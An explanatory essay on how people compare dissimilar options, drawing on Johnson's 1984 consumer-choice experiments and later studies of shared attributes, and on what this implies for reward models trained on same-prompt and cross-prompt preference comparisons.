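# How people compare dissimilar options, and what this means for AI models trained on human preferences

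## Comparing unlike options, and how comparisons train a reward model

Someone choosing the better of two summaries of a news article can check both against the article. One summary may cover more of the main points, and the other may get a figure wrong. If the same reader has to choose between a summary and a recipe for lentil soup, criteria such as coverage of the article or correct cooking times apply to only one of the texts. Most people could still choose, but they would need another basis, perhaps which text is more useful, reads better, or is simply longer.

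Marketing researchers have studied choices between unlike products since at least 1984. This research now matters for AI because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on comparisons. In a same-prompt comparison, the usual kind, a judge (a person or another AI model) sees two answers to one prompt, the user's request, and says which is better. Some researchers also use cross-prompt comparisons, in which the judge chooses between two prompt-and-answer pairs with different prompts. The summary and the recipe make a cross-task comparison, a cross-prompt comparison whose prompts ask for different kinds of work. Whether such comparisons would teach a model to favour superficial features of its answers is an open question. It depends on both how people choose and how the training works.

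### Comparability, and the range from concrete to abstract

*Consumer Choice Strategies for Comparing Noncomparable Alternatives* (Johnson, 1984) defines comparability as the degree to which the same attributes describe the options. Two televisions are highly comparable because both have a screen size and a picture quality. A television and a refrigerator are much less comparable because attributes such as screen size and freezer space apply to only one of them. Texts also vary in comparability. Two summaries of one article share nearly all the attributes that matter, summaries of two different articles share fewer, and a summary and a recipe share fewer still.

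Attributes range from concrete to abstract. Johnson called an attribute more abstract the less directly it denotes particular objects or events, and observed that abstract attributes apply to more things. Screen size applies to televisions, while entertainment value and social status apply to both televisions and stereos. To compare both with a refrigerator, a shopper has to use a more abstract attribute, such as necessity. Necessity is an abstract criterion, meaning a general standard that applies to many kinds of option.

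Johnson described two ways to choose between things that share few concrete attributes, such as a television and a refrigerator. A shopper can compare them on a more abstract attribute that applies to both. Or the shopper can combine the attributes of each product into an overall evaluation and compare the two evaluations, as economists do when they compare guns and butter by their utility. Comparing options on a single attribute is often easier than combining many, but the shopper must first find an attribute that fits both options and then decide how each one rates on it. Johnson therefore expected people to use both methods, and to make more abstract comparisons as the options became less alike. His experiments supported this.

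Price does not fit the scheme because it is concrete, yet even options as different as a refrigerator and a Hawaiian holiday both have one. Johnson treated it separately for that reason. Price is a shared feature, an attribute on which both options have a value however different they are. Texts have many shared features, including length, tone, layout and number of spelling mistakes. Someone comparing a summary with a recipe can judge them on an abstract attribute such as usefulness, but can also use a concrete one such as length.

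### From comparisons to a score

Developers use comparisons when a request has no correct answer to check against. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on training models from human feedback, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No test can mark either poem right or wrong, but a reader can say which is better, even if they couldn't yet write a better one themselves.

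*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train a language model on examples of good work. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and judges mark the one they prefer. The developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores any answer to a prompt with a single number. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that receive high scores.

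Fitting the reward model requires a rule that connects scores with choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952; others have used it to rank sports teams from their match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a judge prefers A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B, so a surprising choice moves the scores much more than an expected one.

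In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state what must be true of judges for this formula to hold. Every answer to a prompt has one fixed true value. Each judge perceives that value plus a personal bias, and picks whichever answer then looks better. The difference between a judge's biases for the two answers follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, with the same spread for every pair. Under these assumptions, judges make mistakes, but not systematically in either direction.

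A judge who gave extra credit to the longer text whenever the tasks differed would break that assumption. This is a criterion shift, a change in the relative weight a judge gives to different features. It differs from an increase in random error, such as when a judge finds the choice hard and guesses more often. Guessing shrinks the gaps between scores, while a criterion shift pushes scores in a consistent direction and does not average out with more comparisons of the same kind.

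The reward model also has very little data about any single answer. Sun and colleagues contrast this with public chatbot leaderboards, where one analysis covered 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In reward modelling, a given answer typically appears in one comparison, so the reward model can score it sensibly only by generalising from features it shares with answers to other prompts. According to Lambert, that single score combines helpfulness and honesty with tone, format and length.

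The score then guides the language model. Developers usually train for a high average score while penalising the model for drifting far from where it started, and a number β sets how strong the penalty is. Rafailov and colleagues give the known solution to this problem. The best model under the objective produces answer y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

(starting probability of y) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

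If two answers were equally likely at the start and have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. A modest difference in score can therefore dominate what the trained model writes, whatever feature caused the difference. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization, which relies on the same two formulas but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

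### What same-prompt comparisons leave open

Only the difference between two scores enters the Bradley-Terry formula. Take any amount c(x) that depends on the prompt x alone, and add it to the score of every answer to that prompt:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

Suppose we add a prompt offset c(x) to the reward r of every answer to prompt x. The difference in reward between two answers A and B is then [r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)], which equals r(x, A) − r(x, B). The offset cancels from every comparison between answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking.

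The table shows two imaginary reward models. Model 2 is model 1 with an offset of 3 for the recipe prompt.

| Answer | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Better summary | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Worse summary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Better recipe | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Worse recipe | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Both models give a 73 per cent chance that a judge prefers the better summary to the worse one, and the same for the recipes. But model 1 gives the better summary a 62 per cent chance of being preferred to the better recipe, while model 2 gives it 8 per cent. Even an unlimited number of same-prompt comparisons could not distinguish the two models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons identify the true reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt.

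This fits poorly with what developers want from a reward model. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) treat the options in preference training as prompt-and-answer pairs, because the goal is one function that can score any pair. Judges, however, compare only answers to the same prompt. The analysis therefore has to assume that all pairs are commensurable, meaning that a reasonable and well-defined comparison exists between any two of them. That is a substantial assumption when one answer is a summary and the other is a recipe, and same-prompt comparisons do not test it.

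In practice, the offsets are partly predictable from the prompt. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) took 4,000 prompts, drew 32 answers to each from five language models, and recorded the average score for every prompt. For one of their reward models, a simple linear predictor using only the prompt explained between 46 and 59 per cent of the variation in those averages, depending on which language model wrote the answers. The researchers speculate that a reward model trained on many prompts with few answers each may learn a single scale because that helps it generalise.

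But a predictable offset can still be wrong. If a reward model scored every recipe three points too high, that error would be perfectly predictable. Their application doesn't show whether the offset is correct either. They used the predictions to send each prompt to the most suitable language model, and because that decision compares language models on one prompt at a time, any offset cancels there too.

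In theory, the offsets make no difference to the main use of a reward model. Adding c(x) multiplies exp(r/β) by the same factor for every answer to the prompt, and scaling the probabilities to add up to one cancels this factor. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that reward functions that differ only by a prompt offset lead to the same best model, so Models 1 and 2 in the table would train identical chatbots. The offsets can matter in practice, and Rafailov and colleagues mention that earlier work normalised the scores to an average of zero on each prompt to reduce their variance, but this remedy needs no cross-prompt comparisons.

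Offsets matter when answers to different prompts compete in one decision. A developer who wants to use only the best answers from a large pool for further training has to rank the whole pool. If the pool is the four texts in the table and the developer keeps two, model 1 selects the better summary and the better recipe, while model 2 selects both recipes. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) introduces an evaluation for this kind of selection and finds that shifting offsets alone can lower the quality of what the reward model selects. Offsets also matter for a fixed quality threshold, because a score of 3 has to mean roughly the same thing for a summary and a recipe. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model without pairs, using four levels of user satisfaction drawn from real conversations, so that every answer is scored on a single scale.

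Cross-prompt comparisons would supply the missing information. If 62 per cent of judges prefer the better summary to the better recipe, then model 2 is wrong. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, the separate offsets reduce to one constant for the entire scale, which has no effect. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to confine comparisons to a single prompt. They also argue that cross-prompt pairs should be easier to judge, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality than two answers to the same prompt do.

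That last argument assumes that a judge's accuracy depends only on the size of the gap in quality. This is plausible when the judge is comparing two summaries, but much less obvious when comparing a good summary with a mediocre recipe, because the judge may have no clear way to see even a wide gap.

### The hypothesis in three links

The comparisons that could fix the offsets are therefore the ones in which judges have the fewest task-specific attributes to work with. The concern about cross-task comparisons can be written as a chain:

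1. Unlike options move judges from task-specific criteria to abstract ones, such as usefulness or overall quality.
2. Judging by abstract criteria puts weight on shallow proxies, which are easily observed features, such as length or fluency, that earn reward in place of the quality they only partly track.
3. The reward model acquires that weight from the comparisons, and the language model then acquires it from the reward model.

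People sometimes describe this as a worry about a model's values. "Values" here means stable tendencies to favour some features of an answer over others, and does not imply that the model holds moral convictions. No known experiment tests all the steps together, so each step needs its own evidence, and any one could fail even if the others held.

The effect of a bias in judges' choices depends on how the reward model fits it. Suppose that judges in cross-task comparisons favour longer texts. The reward model could fit their choices by raising the offset of every prompt that tends to draw long answers. This would distort selection from a mixed pool, but by the lemma above it would leave the ideal trained model unchanged. The reward model could instead add, say, half a point per 100 words to any answer. This bonus would not cancel between answers to the same prompt, because they differ in length.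 A recipe 300 words longer than its rival would gain 1.5 points on it, and would overtake it even if the rival had been better by a full point.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives some reason to expect the general bonus. It argues that when many preferred answers in a dataset share a feature, such as high detail or a polite tone, a Bradley-Terry reward model may give that feature more weight everywhere, including in answers where it is irrelevant. Same-prompt comparisons in the same dataset would counteract the bonus if their judges did not share it. The balance between these two effects would have to be measured, and it probably depends on the proportions of the mixture.

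Abstractness and shallowness are different properties, but they can sound similar, so the step from abstract criteria to shallow proxies is the easiest to take for granted. Necessity is abstract but not shallow, since deciding whether a household needs a refrigerator more than a stereo takes some thought about the household. Length is shallow but concrete, and other concrete attributes, such as the amount of salt in a recipe, are central to quality. So even conclusive evidence that unlike options push judges towards abstract criteria would not show that those judges reward length.

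Length isn't always a shallow feature, either. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known. Whether length is spurious in this sense depends on the prompts and answers. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the article, in which case the reward depends on coverage, and length is only correlated with it. But if the prompt asks for exactly fifty words, length is part of the task.

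If abstract criteria do lead judges to rely on shallow proxies, this most likely happens when they decide how an option rates on the criterion. Johnson noted that a knowledgeable consumer can often recall such a rating, while others have to construct it from concrete attributes, such as by working out how much entertainment a 25-inch colour picture provides. The same would apply to usefulness. An experienced cook can see whether the soup recipe will work, but a judge who has never cooked may go by how detailed it looks. If so, the size of the effect would depend on what judges know and how much time they have, and careful experts might not show it at all.

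Judges might also rely on shallow features without using an abstract criterion, by comparing the two texts directly on a feature both have. They might pick the longer text because it is longer, as a shopper might pick the cheaper product. So if an experiment found that judges gave extra weight to length in cross-task comparisons, that would not by itself show that abstraction was the cause.

The extra weight on shallow proxies also has to be measured against same-prompt comparisons, which have this problem too, since length may be the most visible difference between two summaries of nearly equal quality. A judge who has to ask how useful a text is may even pay less attention to polish than one who is choosing between two similar drafts, in which case cross-task comparisons would reduce the weight on shallow proxies.

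## Johnson's 1984 experiments on choosing between unlike products

Johnson ran two small experiments with University of Chicago students to test the first step, whether unlike options lead people to use abstract criteria. He wanted to know whether people compare unlike products attribute by attribute or only judge which is better overall.

### Two strategies and how to tell them apart

Johnson called the side-by-side method a within-attribute strategy, whether the attribute is concrete, like screen size, or abstract, like necessity. He called comparing overall evaluations an across-attribute strategy.

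Johnson assumed that people balance choosing well against saving effort. He reasoned that as products become less alike, shared attributes become harder to find, until evaluating each product overall takes less work. He therefore expected people to shift gradually from the within-attribute strategy to the across-attribute one.

The rival hypothesis was that people switch entirely to overall evaluations as soon as the products come from different categories. If so, they should compare a television and a stereo as abstractly as a television and a car. If the shift is gradual, their comparison of a television and a stereo should be less abstract than that, but more abstract than a comparison of two products from the same category. Johnson therefore needed three levels of comparability to distinguish the two hypotheses.

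To set the levels of similarity, Johnson had five people rate how alike 12 durable products were. Eight of the products formed three clear clusters: transport (bicycles, motorcycles and cars), home entertainment (televisions, stereos and video recorders) and appliances (washers and refrigerators). He then made same-product pairs, such as two televisions; same-cluster pairs, such as a television and a stereo; and cross-cluster pairs, such as a bicycle and a washer.

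### Experiment 1: explaining someone else's choice

Eleven students each heard 22 short scenarios about another person. In one, Susan has enough birthday money for either a bicycle or a stereo, has already picked a model of each, and must choose between them. The students explained aloud how she would decide and which criteria she would use. The third-person format kept them from simply recalling a decision of their own or declaring an obvious favourite. Johnson acknowledged that the format might also lead people to describe a strategy that is easy to justify instead of the one they would use themselves.

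Two coders who did not know the hypotheses listed every attribute the students mentioned in the transcripts, and marked whether the student had compared the products on it or had only described one or both of them. They agreed on 717 attributes, and each listed about 70 that the other did not. Johnson analysed only the attributes that both coders had listed and marked the same way. A separate group of 11 marketing students rated how abstract each attribute was, from 0 (very concrete) to 10 (very abstract). Johnson dropped three of them because their ratings agreed poorly with the others', and averaged the ratings of the remaining eight.

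Leaving price aside, the mean abstractness of the comparisons was 4.33 for same-product pairs, 5.95 for same-cluster pairs and 7.11 for cross-cluster pairs. Both increases were statistically significant, as expected if the shift to abstract comparisons is gradual. Use and commuting were the most common bases of comparison for same-cluster pairs. For cross-cluster pairs, necessity was by far the most common, with 19 of the 64 comparisons, followed by importance with four.

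Part of this increase follows from the design. A bicycle and a stereo share few concrete attributes, so anyone who compares them on something other than price will usually have to be more abstract. But the students could also have compared weight, size or colour, and they most often chose necessity instead, which required them to think about the buyer's life. This is some evidence against the idea that unlike options lead people directly to superficial features. It is limited because people explaining someone else's decision may prefer reasons that sound sensible.

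### Experiment 2: choosing between described products

In the second experiment, 12 students made the choices themselves. They saw 15 pairs of hypothetical products on a screen, five at each level of comparability. Each product had a price and three concrete attributes, with values typical of those in *Consumer Reports*, a product-testing magazine. The students thought aloud, chose a product and rated the strength of their preference, while a camera system recorded where they looked. This task is closer to comparing two AI answers, because the person comparing them also has the details in view.

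Mean abstractness was 2.25 for same-product pairs, 5.88 for same-cluster pairs and 7.25 for cross-cluster pairs, and each increase was again significant. The same-product comparisons were much more concrete than in experiment 1, where students had no descriptions, but the cross-cluster comparisons were about as abstract as before. The two experiments used different tasks and somewhat different pairs, so this contrast is only suggestive. Concrete details may keep a comparison concrete only when the same details describe both options.

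Students also rarely compared unlike products on anything except price, which the averages don't show. The 12 students made 60 choices at each level. The coders found 69 nonprice comparisons for the same-product pairs and 24 for the cross-cluster pairs, so at least 36 of the 60 cross-cluster choices contained none. The figure of 7.25 therefore describes a minority of those choices. In the others, students may have compared prices, formed overall evaluations or talked about one product at a time.

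Across both experiments, students mentioned fewer attributes per pair as the products became less alike, from 3.9 for same-product pairs to 3.2 for same-cluster pairs and 2.9 for cross-cluster pairs. The number of comparisons also fell, from 1.3 to 1.1 and then 0.8. People may have thought less carefully about unlike products, or a single broad consideration, such as whether the household already had a working washer, may have been enough to settle the choice.

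Johnson used the eye tracking to look for the move to overall evaluations. He counted a sequence as within-attribute if a student looked at an attribute of one product, then at the corresponding attribute of the other, and then back at the first. He counted it as across-attribute if the student looked three times in a row at attributes of the same product. He lost one student's data to a bad tape. For eight of the remaining 11 students, the share of across-attribute sequences rose significantly as the products became less comparable.

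If the sequences Johnson reports for all 11 students are pooled, the across-attribute share is 46 per cent for same-product pairs, 80 per cent for same-cluster pairs and 78 per cent for cross-cluster pairs. Seven students had a lower share for cross-cluster pairs than for same-cluster pairs. The eye movements fit a shift to across-attribute processing, but the shift looks more like a single jump than a gradual change. The evidence for a gradual change comes from what students said.

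Johnson pointed out that the eye movements are also ambiguous. A student judging how practical a refrigerator is may look from one of its attributes to the next, just like a student forming an overall evaluation. And the nonprice attributes described for a refrigerator and a television do not correspond, so students have less reason to look back and forth between the two products, whatever their strategy.

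In a third study from his doctoral research, Johnson asked people directly about their strategies. Participants read the scenarios from experiment 2 with descriptions of the products, then chose which of three sample accounts best matched how they would decide. The accounts illustrated a within-attribute strategy with abstraction, an across-attribute strategy and a mixture of the two. For noncomparable products, people chose the within-attribute account in 63 per cent of cases. This agrees with the spoken evidence but has the same weakness, because people may not know how they decide.

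### What knowledge changed

Johnson also examined whether people who know a product well compare it differently. Students rated their knowledge of each product from 0 (complete ignorance) to 20 (the knowledge of an engineer or other professional in the field). These ratings had no detectable effect on how abstract the comparisons were in either experiment. Johnson suggested that knowledge may make both strategies easier to about the same degree, since an expert can recall both how entertaining a stereo is and an overall opinion of it.

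The test was weak because few students were experts on both products in a pair. Students rated their knowledge of both products in the top quarter of the scale for only 8 per cent of the noncomparable pairs. These ratings were also the students' own estimates of their knowledge, which may have been inaccurate.

Knowledge could matter in ways this measure would miss. Johnson and Lehmann (1997), in *Consumer Experience and Consideration Sets for Brands and Product Categories*, asked 123 people which foods or drinks they would seriously consider buying or consuming. More experienced consumers considered more options. They also considered more unusual options when these came from several categories, such as popcorn, yogurt and apples, but not when they were brands of a single product.

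Johnson measured which criteria students used but not how well they applied them, which is the more important gap for AI training. His result doesn't show whether novices rely more on shallow proxies than experts do when both judge by the same abstract criterion.

### Price, a concrete attribute that every product has

Among the attributes in Johnson's experiments, price is the closest equivalent to the length of a text. If people rely on whatever is easy to compare when products have little else in common, price should make up a larger share of their comparisons as products become less alike.

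| | Same product | Same cluster | Cross-cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price as share of all comparisons, experiment 1 | 10.4% | 21.3% | 13.5% |
| Price as share of all comparisons, experiment 2 | 37.8% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
| Mean abstractness in experiment 2, price left out | 2.25 | 5.88 | 7.25 |
| Mean abstractness in experiment 2, counting price as 0 | 1.40 | 3.59 | 4.24 |

Price's share of all comparisons differed most between the experiments, at 14.8 per cent in experiment 1 and 38.9 per cent in experiment 2. Johnson did not find this surprising, since only the second experiment showed students a price. Showing the price seems to have affected how often students compared products on price much more than the products' similarity did.

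In experiment 2, price's share of comparisons was 3.7 percentage points higher for cross-cluster pairs than for same-product pairs. The cross-cluster pairs produced only 41 comparisons in total, so the standard error of that difference would be about nine points even if every comparison were independent. The data are therefore compatible with no difference, and also with a fairly large one in either direction.

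In experiment 1, price comparisons were most common for same-cluster pairs, the middle level of similarity, and Johnson found a likely reason. Twelve of the 17 price comparisons for these pairs involved products with very different prices, such as a car and a bicycle. Among all the noncomparable pairs with smaller price differences, price accounted for 13.3 per cent of comparisons, not much more than the 10.4 per cent for same-product pairs. People may talk about price mainly when prices differ a lot, and unlike products tended to differ more in price. Johnson called for research to separate the effect of price differences from that of product dissimilarity.

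Comparisons between texts have the same problem. A summary and a computer program will often differ more in length than two summaries do, so judges might mention length more often in cross-task comparisons only because the differences are larger. A fair test would have to match the cross-task and same-task pairs on how much their lengths differ.

The last row of the table uses an assumed score of 0 (completely concrete) for price, because Johnson reports no abstractness rating for it. The averages in that row are much lower, but they still rise as the products become less alike. About two in five comparisons between the least similar products were about price, so students used an abstract criterion in some comparisons and a concrete, visible one in others.

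Price is a good reason to choose one product over another, and students can mention it often without giving it much weight, so these findings don't show that price had too much influence. To measure that weight, researchers need to vary the shared feature and observe which option people choose.

### Why people might keep comparing attributes

Johnson could not say why the students kept looking for shared attributes when they could have compared overall evaluations. One possible reason was that comparing two products on a shared attribute, such as necessity, is so easy that it makes up for the effort of thinking of the attribute.

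Another possible reason was accuracy. "25.5 miles per gallon" describes a car precisely, while "economical" describes it vaguely. If attributes become less precise as they become more abstract, overall evaluations are the least precise of all, and people who compare products on necessity may make fewer mistakes than people who compare overall evaluations. Johnson called this idea highly speculative. It would also mean that random error grows as options become less alike, because even the within-attribute strategy must then use vaguer attributes.

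Johnson was already estimating a formal model of the error and effort in each strategy, which he published in 1986. The reasoning behind it predicts that people's strategies depend on how much effort it takes to find a shared attribute and rate the options on it. When this is easy, people should keep comparing attributes even if the products are very different. As it gets harder, they should turn to overall evaluations. People could therefore use different strategies for two equally unlike pairs if one pair is harder to compare on a shared attribute.

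Another explanation is that overall evaluations may be meaningful only within a category. In Johnson's example, Budweiser may be a good beer and Coke a very good soft drink, but it doesn't follow that Coke is better than Budweiser. This resembles the problem of prompt offsets in a reward model. A judge may be sure that one text is an excellent summary and another only a fair recipe, and still have no scale on which to compare the two.

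If so, judges making cross-task comparisons would have to create a common scale during the comparison, rather than draw on an offset they already had in mind, and their answer could depend on the criterion they happened to choose. Asking which text is more necessary might give a different offset from asking which is better written, and a reward model would learn some mixture of the two.

Johnson also suggested two reasons unrelated to error or effort. Within-attribute comparisons are easier to justify to other people, and some consumers may not think to compare overall evaluations.

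### Larger choice sets and conflicting results

Both 1984 experiments offered two products at a time. Johnson's *Comparability and Hierarchical Processing in Multialternative Choice* (1988) examined choices among more options. Johnson and Lehmann cite this work among the evidence that people rely more on comparing whole alternatives, and less on comparing single attributes, when choosing between categories than when choosing between brands.

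The number of products in each category also affects how people choose. *The Differential Processing of Product Category and Noncomparable Choice Alternatives* (Johnson, 1989) compared choices between single products from different categories with choices in which each category contained several products. With several products per category, people worked more top-down, as when a shopper decides to buy a television and then looks at models. With single products, they worked more bottom-up, building a basis for comparison from the products in front of them.

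The 1984 findings therefore apply most directly to choices between a few specific things, such as a judge's choice between one summary and one recipe. They may apply less directly to someone sorting a hundred mixed answers, who might begin by deciding which kinds of task matter most.

*Product-Level Choice* (Park and Smith, 1989), in the same issue of the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reported results that conflict with Johnson's account. People with well-defined purchase goals derived their criteria from those goals, not from the products. They evaluated each product as a whole instead of comparing attributes, and relied less on price than earlier research had reported. Even people without a specific goal did not form and use their criteria in the bottom-up way.

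The difference may lie partly in the task. Susan has birthday money and two options, but no stated purpose for the present. People who compare AI answers usually have instructions, which may work more like a purchase goal. Bettman and Sujan had already argued that the way people choose depends on whether they have a criterion ready, not on how comparable the products are.

*Comparability and Comparison Levels Used in Choices among Consumer Products* (Corfman, 1991) comes closest to an independent test of Johnson's main result. People chose among durable goods and gave their criteria in an interactive survey. They tended to use abstract criteria even when they could easily have compared the items on concrete attributes. If people already judge similar products by abstract criteria, the effect of making products less alike may be smaller in ordinary choices than the move from 2.25 to 7.25 in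 experiment 2.

There is no known direct replication of either 1984 experiment. Johnson and Lehmann cite four works for the conclusion that people judge categories by more abstract attributes than they use to judge brands, but Johnson wrote or co-wrote all of them except Corfman's. The basic finding is plausible and appeared in both of Johnson's experiments, but one had 11 students and the other 12, choosing among bicycles, washers and similar goods. The size of the effect for texts is unknown.

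### Whether the choices got worse

Johnson did not measure whether people chose less well when the products were less alike. A student's preference for a bicycle over a stereo cannot be checked against a correct answer, and the analysis did not test whether students would make the same choice again. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about random error. They also do not demonstrate a criterion shift, because Johnson recorded which attributes students compared but not how much weight each had in the choice.

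Economists have measured errors more directly, with options that have the same kinds of attributes. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, Shubatt and Yang (2024) studied choices such as those between lotteries or between plans that pay out money on different dates. Their measure of difficulty uses the ratio of the options' difference in value to their dissimilarity. If one payment plan is worth $10 more than another, the choice is easy when the plans differ in a single payment, and harder when each plan pays more on some dates.

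The ratio predicted how often people chose inconsistently, how unsure they felt and how long they took. It also predicted errors, including in a separate lottery experiment whose incentives gave every choice a correct answer. The researchers assigned problems at random, so differences between people cannot easily explain why choices were less consistent on harder problems. But all lotteries share the same features, prizes and probabilities, so these experiments do not cover options as different as a television and a refrigerator.

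The ratio may help to explain why Corfman also found that people had more difficulty choosing between more comparable items. Two similar televisions may be almost equally good, so the choice is hard even if their screens are easy to compare. A household without a washer may have no trouble choosing one over a second bicycle, even though the two products have little in common.

The same two influences apply to AI answers. Sun and colleagues argued that answers to different prompts should be easier to compare than answers to the same prompt, because they tend to differ more in quality. But if the quality gap doubles while the texts become three times as dissimilar, the ratio of quality gap to dissimilarity falls by a third, and Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that people would make more errors. The spread of random error would then vary from pair to pair, whereas the Bradley-Terry model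 assumes it is constant.

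## Experiments on features that both options share

Johnson counted how often students mentioned price, which does not measure how much price influenced their choices. Other researchers have measured the influence of shared features more directly, by varying whether both options or only one had a value for a feature. People gave a feature more weight when both options had it. These experiments are relevant to whether judges might favour a longer or more polished text without using any abstract criterion.

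### Predicting college grades from two scores

Paul Slovic and Douglas MacPhillamy published the original experiments in 1974. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* (Kivetz and Simonson, 2000) describes the task. Participants read about pairs of hypothetical high-school students and predicted how much the two would differ in their average college grades. Each student had two scores. One was for something both students were scored on, such as English skills. The other was for something only that student was scored on, such as quantitative aptitude for student A and need to achieve success for student B.

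Slovic and MacPhillamy used regression to estimate how much each score contributed to the predictions. The same dimension counted for more when both students had a score on it than when only one did, so the difference was not due to people thinking that English mattered more than aptitude. Slovic and MacPhillamy attributed the extra weight to the "direct and unambiguous comparison" that a shared dimension allows.

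They also tried to remove the effect by warning participants about it, giving feedback after each judgement that encouraged equal weights, and paying participants for weighting the dimensions equally. They put all three dimensions on the same scale and explained how the scores were distributed. None of this reduced the extra weight on the shared dimension.

If the same is true of texts, telling judges to ignore length would not be enough to stop them from rewarding it in cross-task comparisons. But Slovic and MacPhillamy's participants had only two scores for each student and could not look further into the score that was hard to compare, whereas a judge with two whole texts can look more closely at whatever is hard to compare.

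### Choices that go round in a circle

Kivetz and Simonson tested whether the pull of a shared feature is strong enough to make people's choices inconsistent. About 3,000 people, recruited at an airport and a science museum, took part in their studies. One problem involved three health clubs:

| | Club A | Club B | Club C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | $230 | $420 | not available |
| Variety of machines | average | not available | very good |
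| Driving time | not available | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |

People saw two clubs at a time, and each pair shared exactly one attribute. A was cheaper than B, B was closer than C, and C had better machines than A. Someone who always picked the club that was better on the shared attribute would choose A over B, B over C and C over A, which no consistent ranking allows.

Kivetz and Simonson used five sets of options: health clubs, portable computers, yogurts, cordless phones and candidates for Congress. Different people chose from each pair. In all 15 pairs, most people chose the option that was better on the shared attribute. That option's share of choices ranged from 61 to 79 per cent and averaged two-thirds.

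In other studies, each person made all three choices. These choices formed the predicted circle for 28 per cent of the 94 people choosing between computers, 14 per cent of the 142 choosing between yogurts and 12 per cent of the 131 choosing between phones. Only two of these 367 people made choices that formed a circle in the opposite direction, whereas guessing would have produced about as many circles in one direction as in the other.

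A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each option a single score, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If two-thirds of judges followed the shared attribute in each of the three pairs, the best-fitting model would give all three clubs the same score, and the effect would cancel out. The effect would not cancel out in cross-task comparisons of texts, because length is a shared feature of every pair. The longer text would have the advantage whether the judge was comparing a summary with a recipe or a recipe with a computer program, and a reward model could fit these choices by giving length more weight.

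An alternative explanation is that people guessed the missing values differently for each pair. To test this, Kivetz and Simonson showed everyone all three options before saying that one was out of stock. Although everyone now had the same information, between 63 and 68 per cent still chose the option that was better on the attribute shared by the remaining two.

They also filled in the missing computer specifications with values near the middle of the market range. This reversed the majority preference in every pair, because the computer that was better on the one shared attribute was now worse on the other two. This suggests that people had not originally assumed average values for the missing specifications. Describing the options in sentences instead of a table did not noticeably change the original effect.

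People's explanations suggest that they formed a tentative preference from the shared attribute and then interpreted missing values to suit it. In their written explanations, 115 museum visitors counted a missing value against an option in 20 per cent of cases when that option was worse on the shared attribute, but in 10 per cent when it was better. "Usually driving time is not a problem for me," one visitor wrote. Among another 64 people, who thought aloud as they chose, the figures were 42 and 28 per cent.

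People also found the choice easier when they picked the option that was better on the shared attribute. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated the difficulty of these choices 3.4 on average, compared with 4.1 when they picked the other option. They picked the option that was better on the shared attribute in 68 per cent of the choices they rated easy and 57 per cent of those they rated difficult. If this held for texts, a developer who discarded the comparisons that judges found hard would be keeping the more biased ones.

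### Who resisted, and what happened to later choices

Kivetz and Simonson conclude that people are less prone to favour the option that is better on a shared attribute if they think about which attributes matter before they choose. They asked 150 people to rate how important each attribute was before choosing. For one pair of computers, 43 per cent chose the option that was better on the shared attribute, compared with 64 per cent in the earlier study without ratings. For one pair of yogurts, the figures were 50 per cent with ratings and 70 per cent without.

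This result looks weaker across all six pairs. The average share fell only from 67.5 to 63.5 per cent, and the share rose in three pairs. The experiment also compared its participants with people from an earlier study, not with a group assigned at random at the same time.

Kivetz and Simonson report a similar result for people with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking. They gave 190 people a standard questionnaire and split them in half by score. Across nine pairs of options, the low scorers chose the option that was better on the shared attribute 71 per cent of the time on average, and the high scorers did so 64 per cent of the time.

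But in five of the nine pairs, the high scorers followed the shared attribute more often than the low scorers did. Most high scorers ranked the phones consistently, preferring A to B, B to C and A to C. This looks more like having steadier views about what matters in a phone than avoiding shared attributes. Careful judges might therefore still favour longer texts if they thought length was good, but they would be more likely to do so to the same degree in every comparison.

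The choices also affected people's tastes. Afterwards, people rated an attribute as more important if both options had shown a value for it. For yogurts, the average rating was 7.1 out of 10 when the attribute had been shared and 5.9 when it had not.

Shared attributes also affected later choices. Kivetz and Simonson had 348 people make two choices with missing information and then a third with complete information. In the yogurt version, the only shared attribute in the first two choices was taste for some people and vitamin content for the others. Everyone then chose between the same two yogurts, which had equal fat but differed in taste and vitamins. People were more likely to choose the yogurt that was better on the attribute shared earlier, with a difference of 26 percentage points between the groups. In the computer version, the difference was 15 points.

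Another 200 people did about ten minutes of unrelated tasks before the final choice. The differences were 23 points for yogurts and 12 for computers, and only the yogurt difference was statistically significant. Kivetz and Simonson do not claim that the change is permanent.

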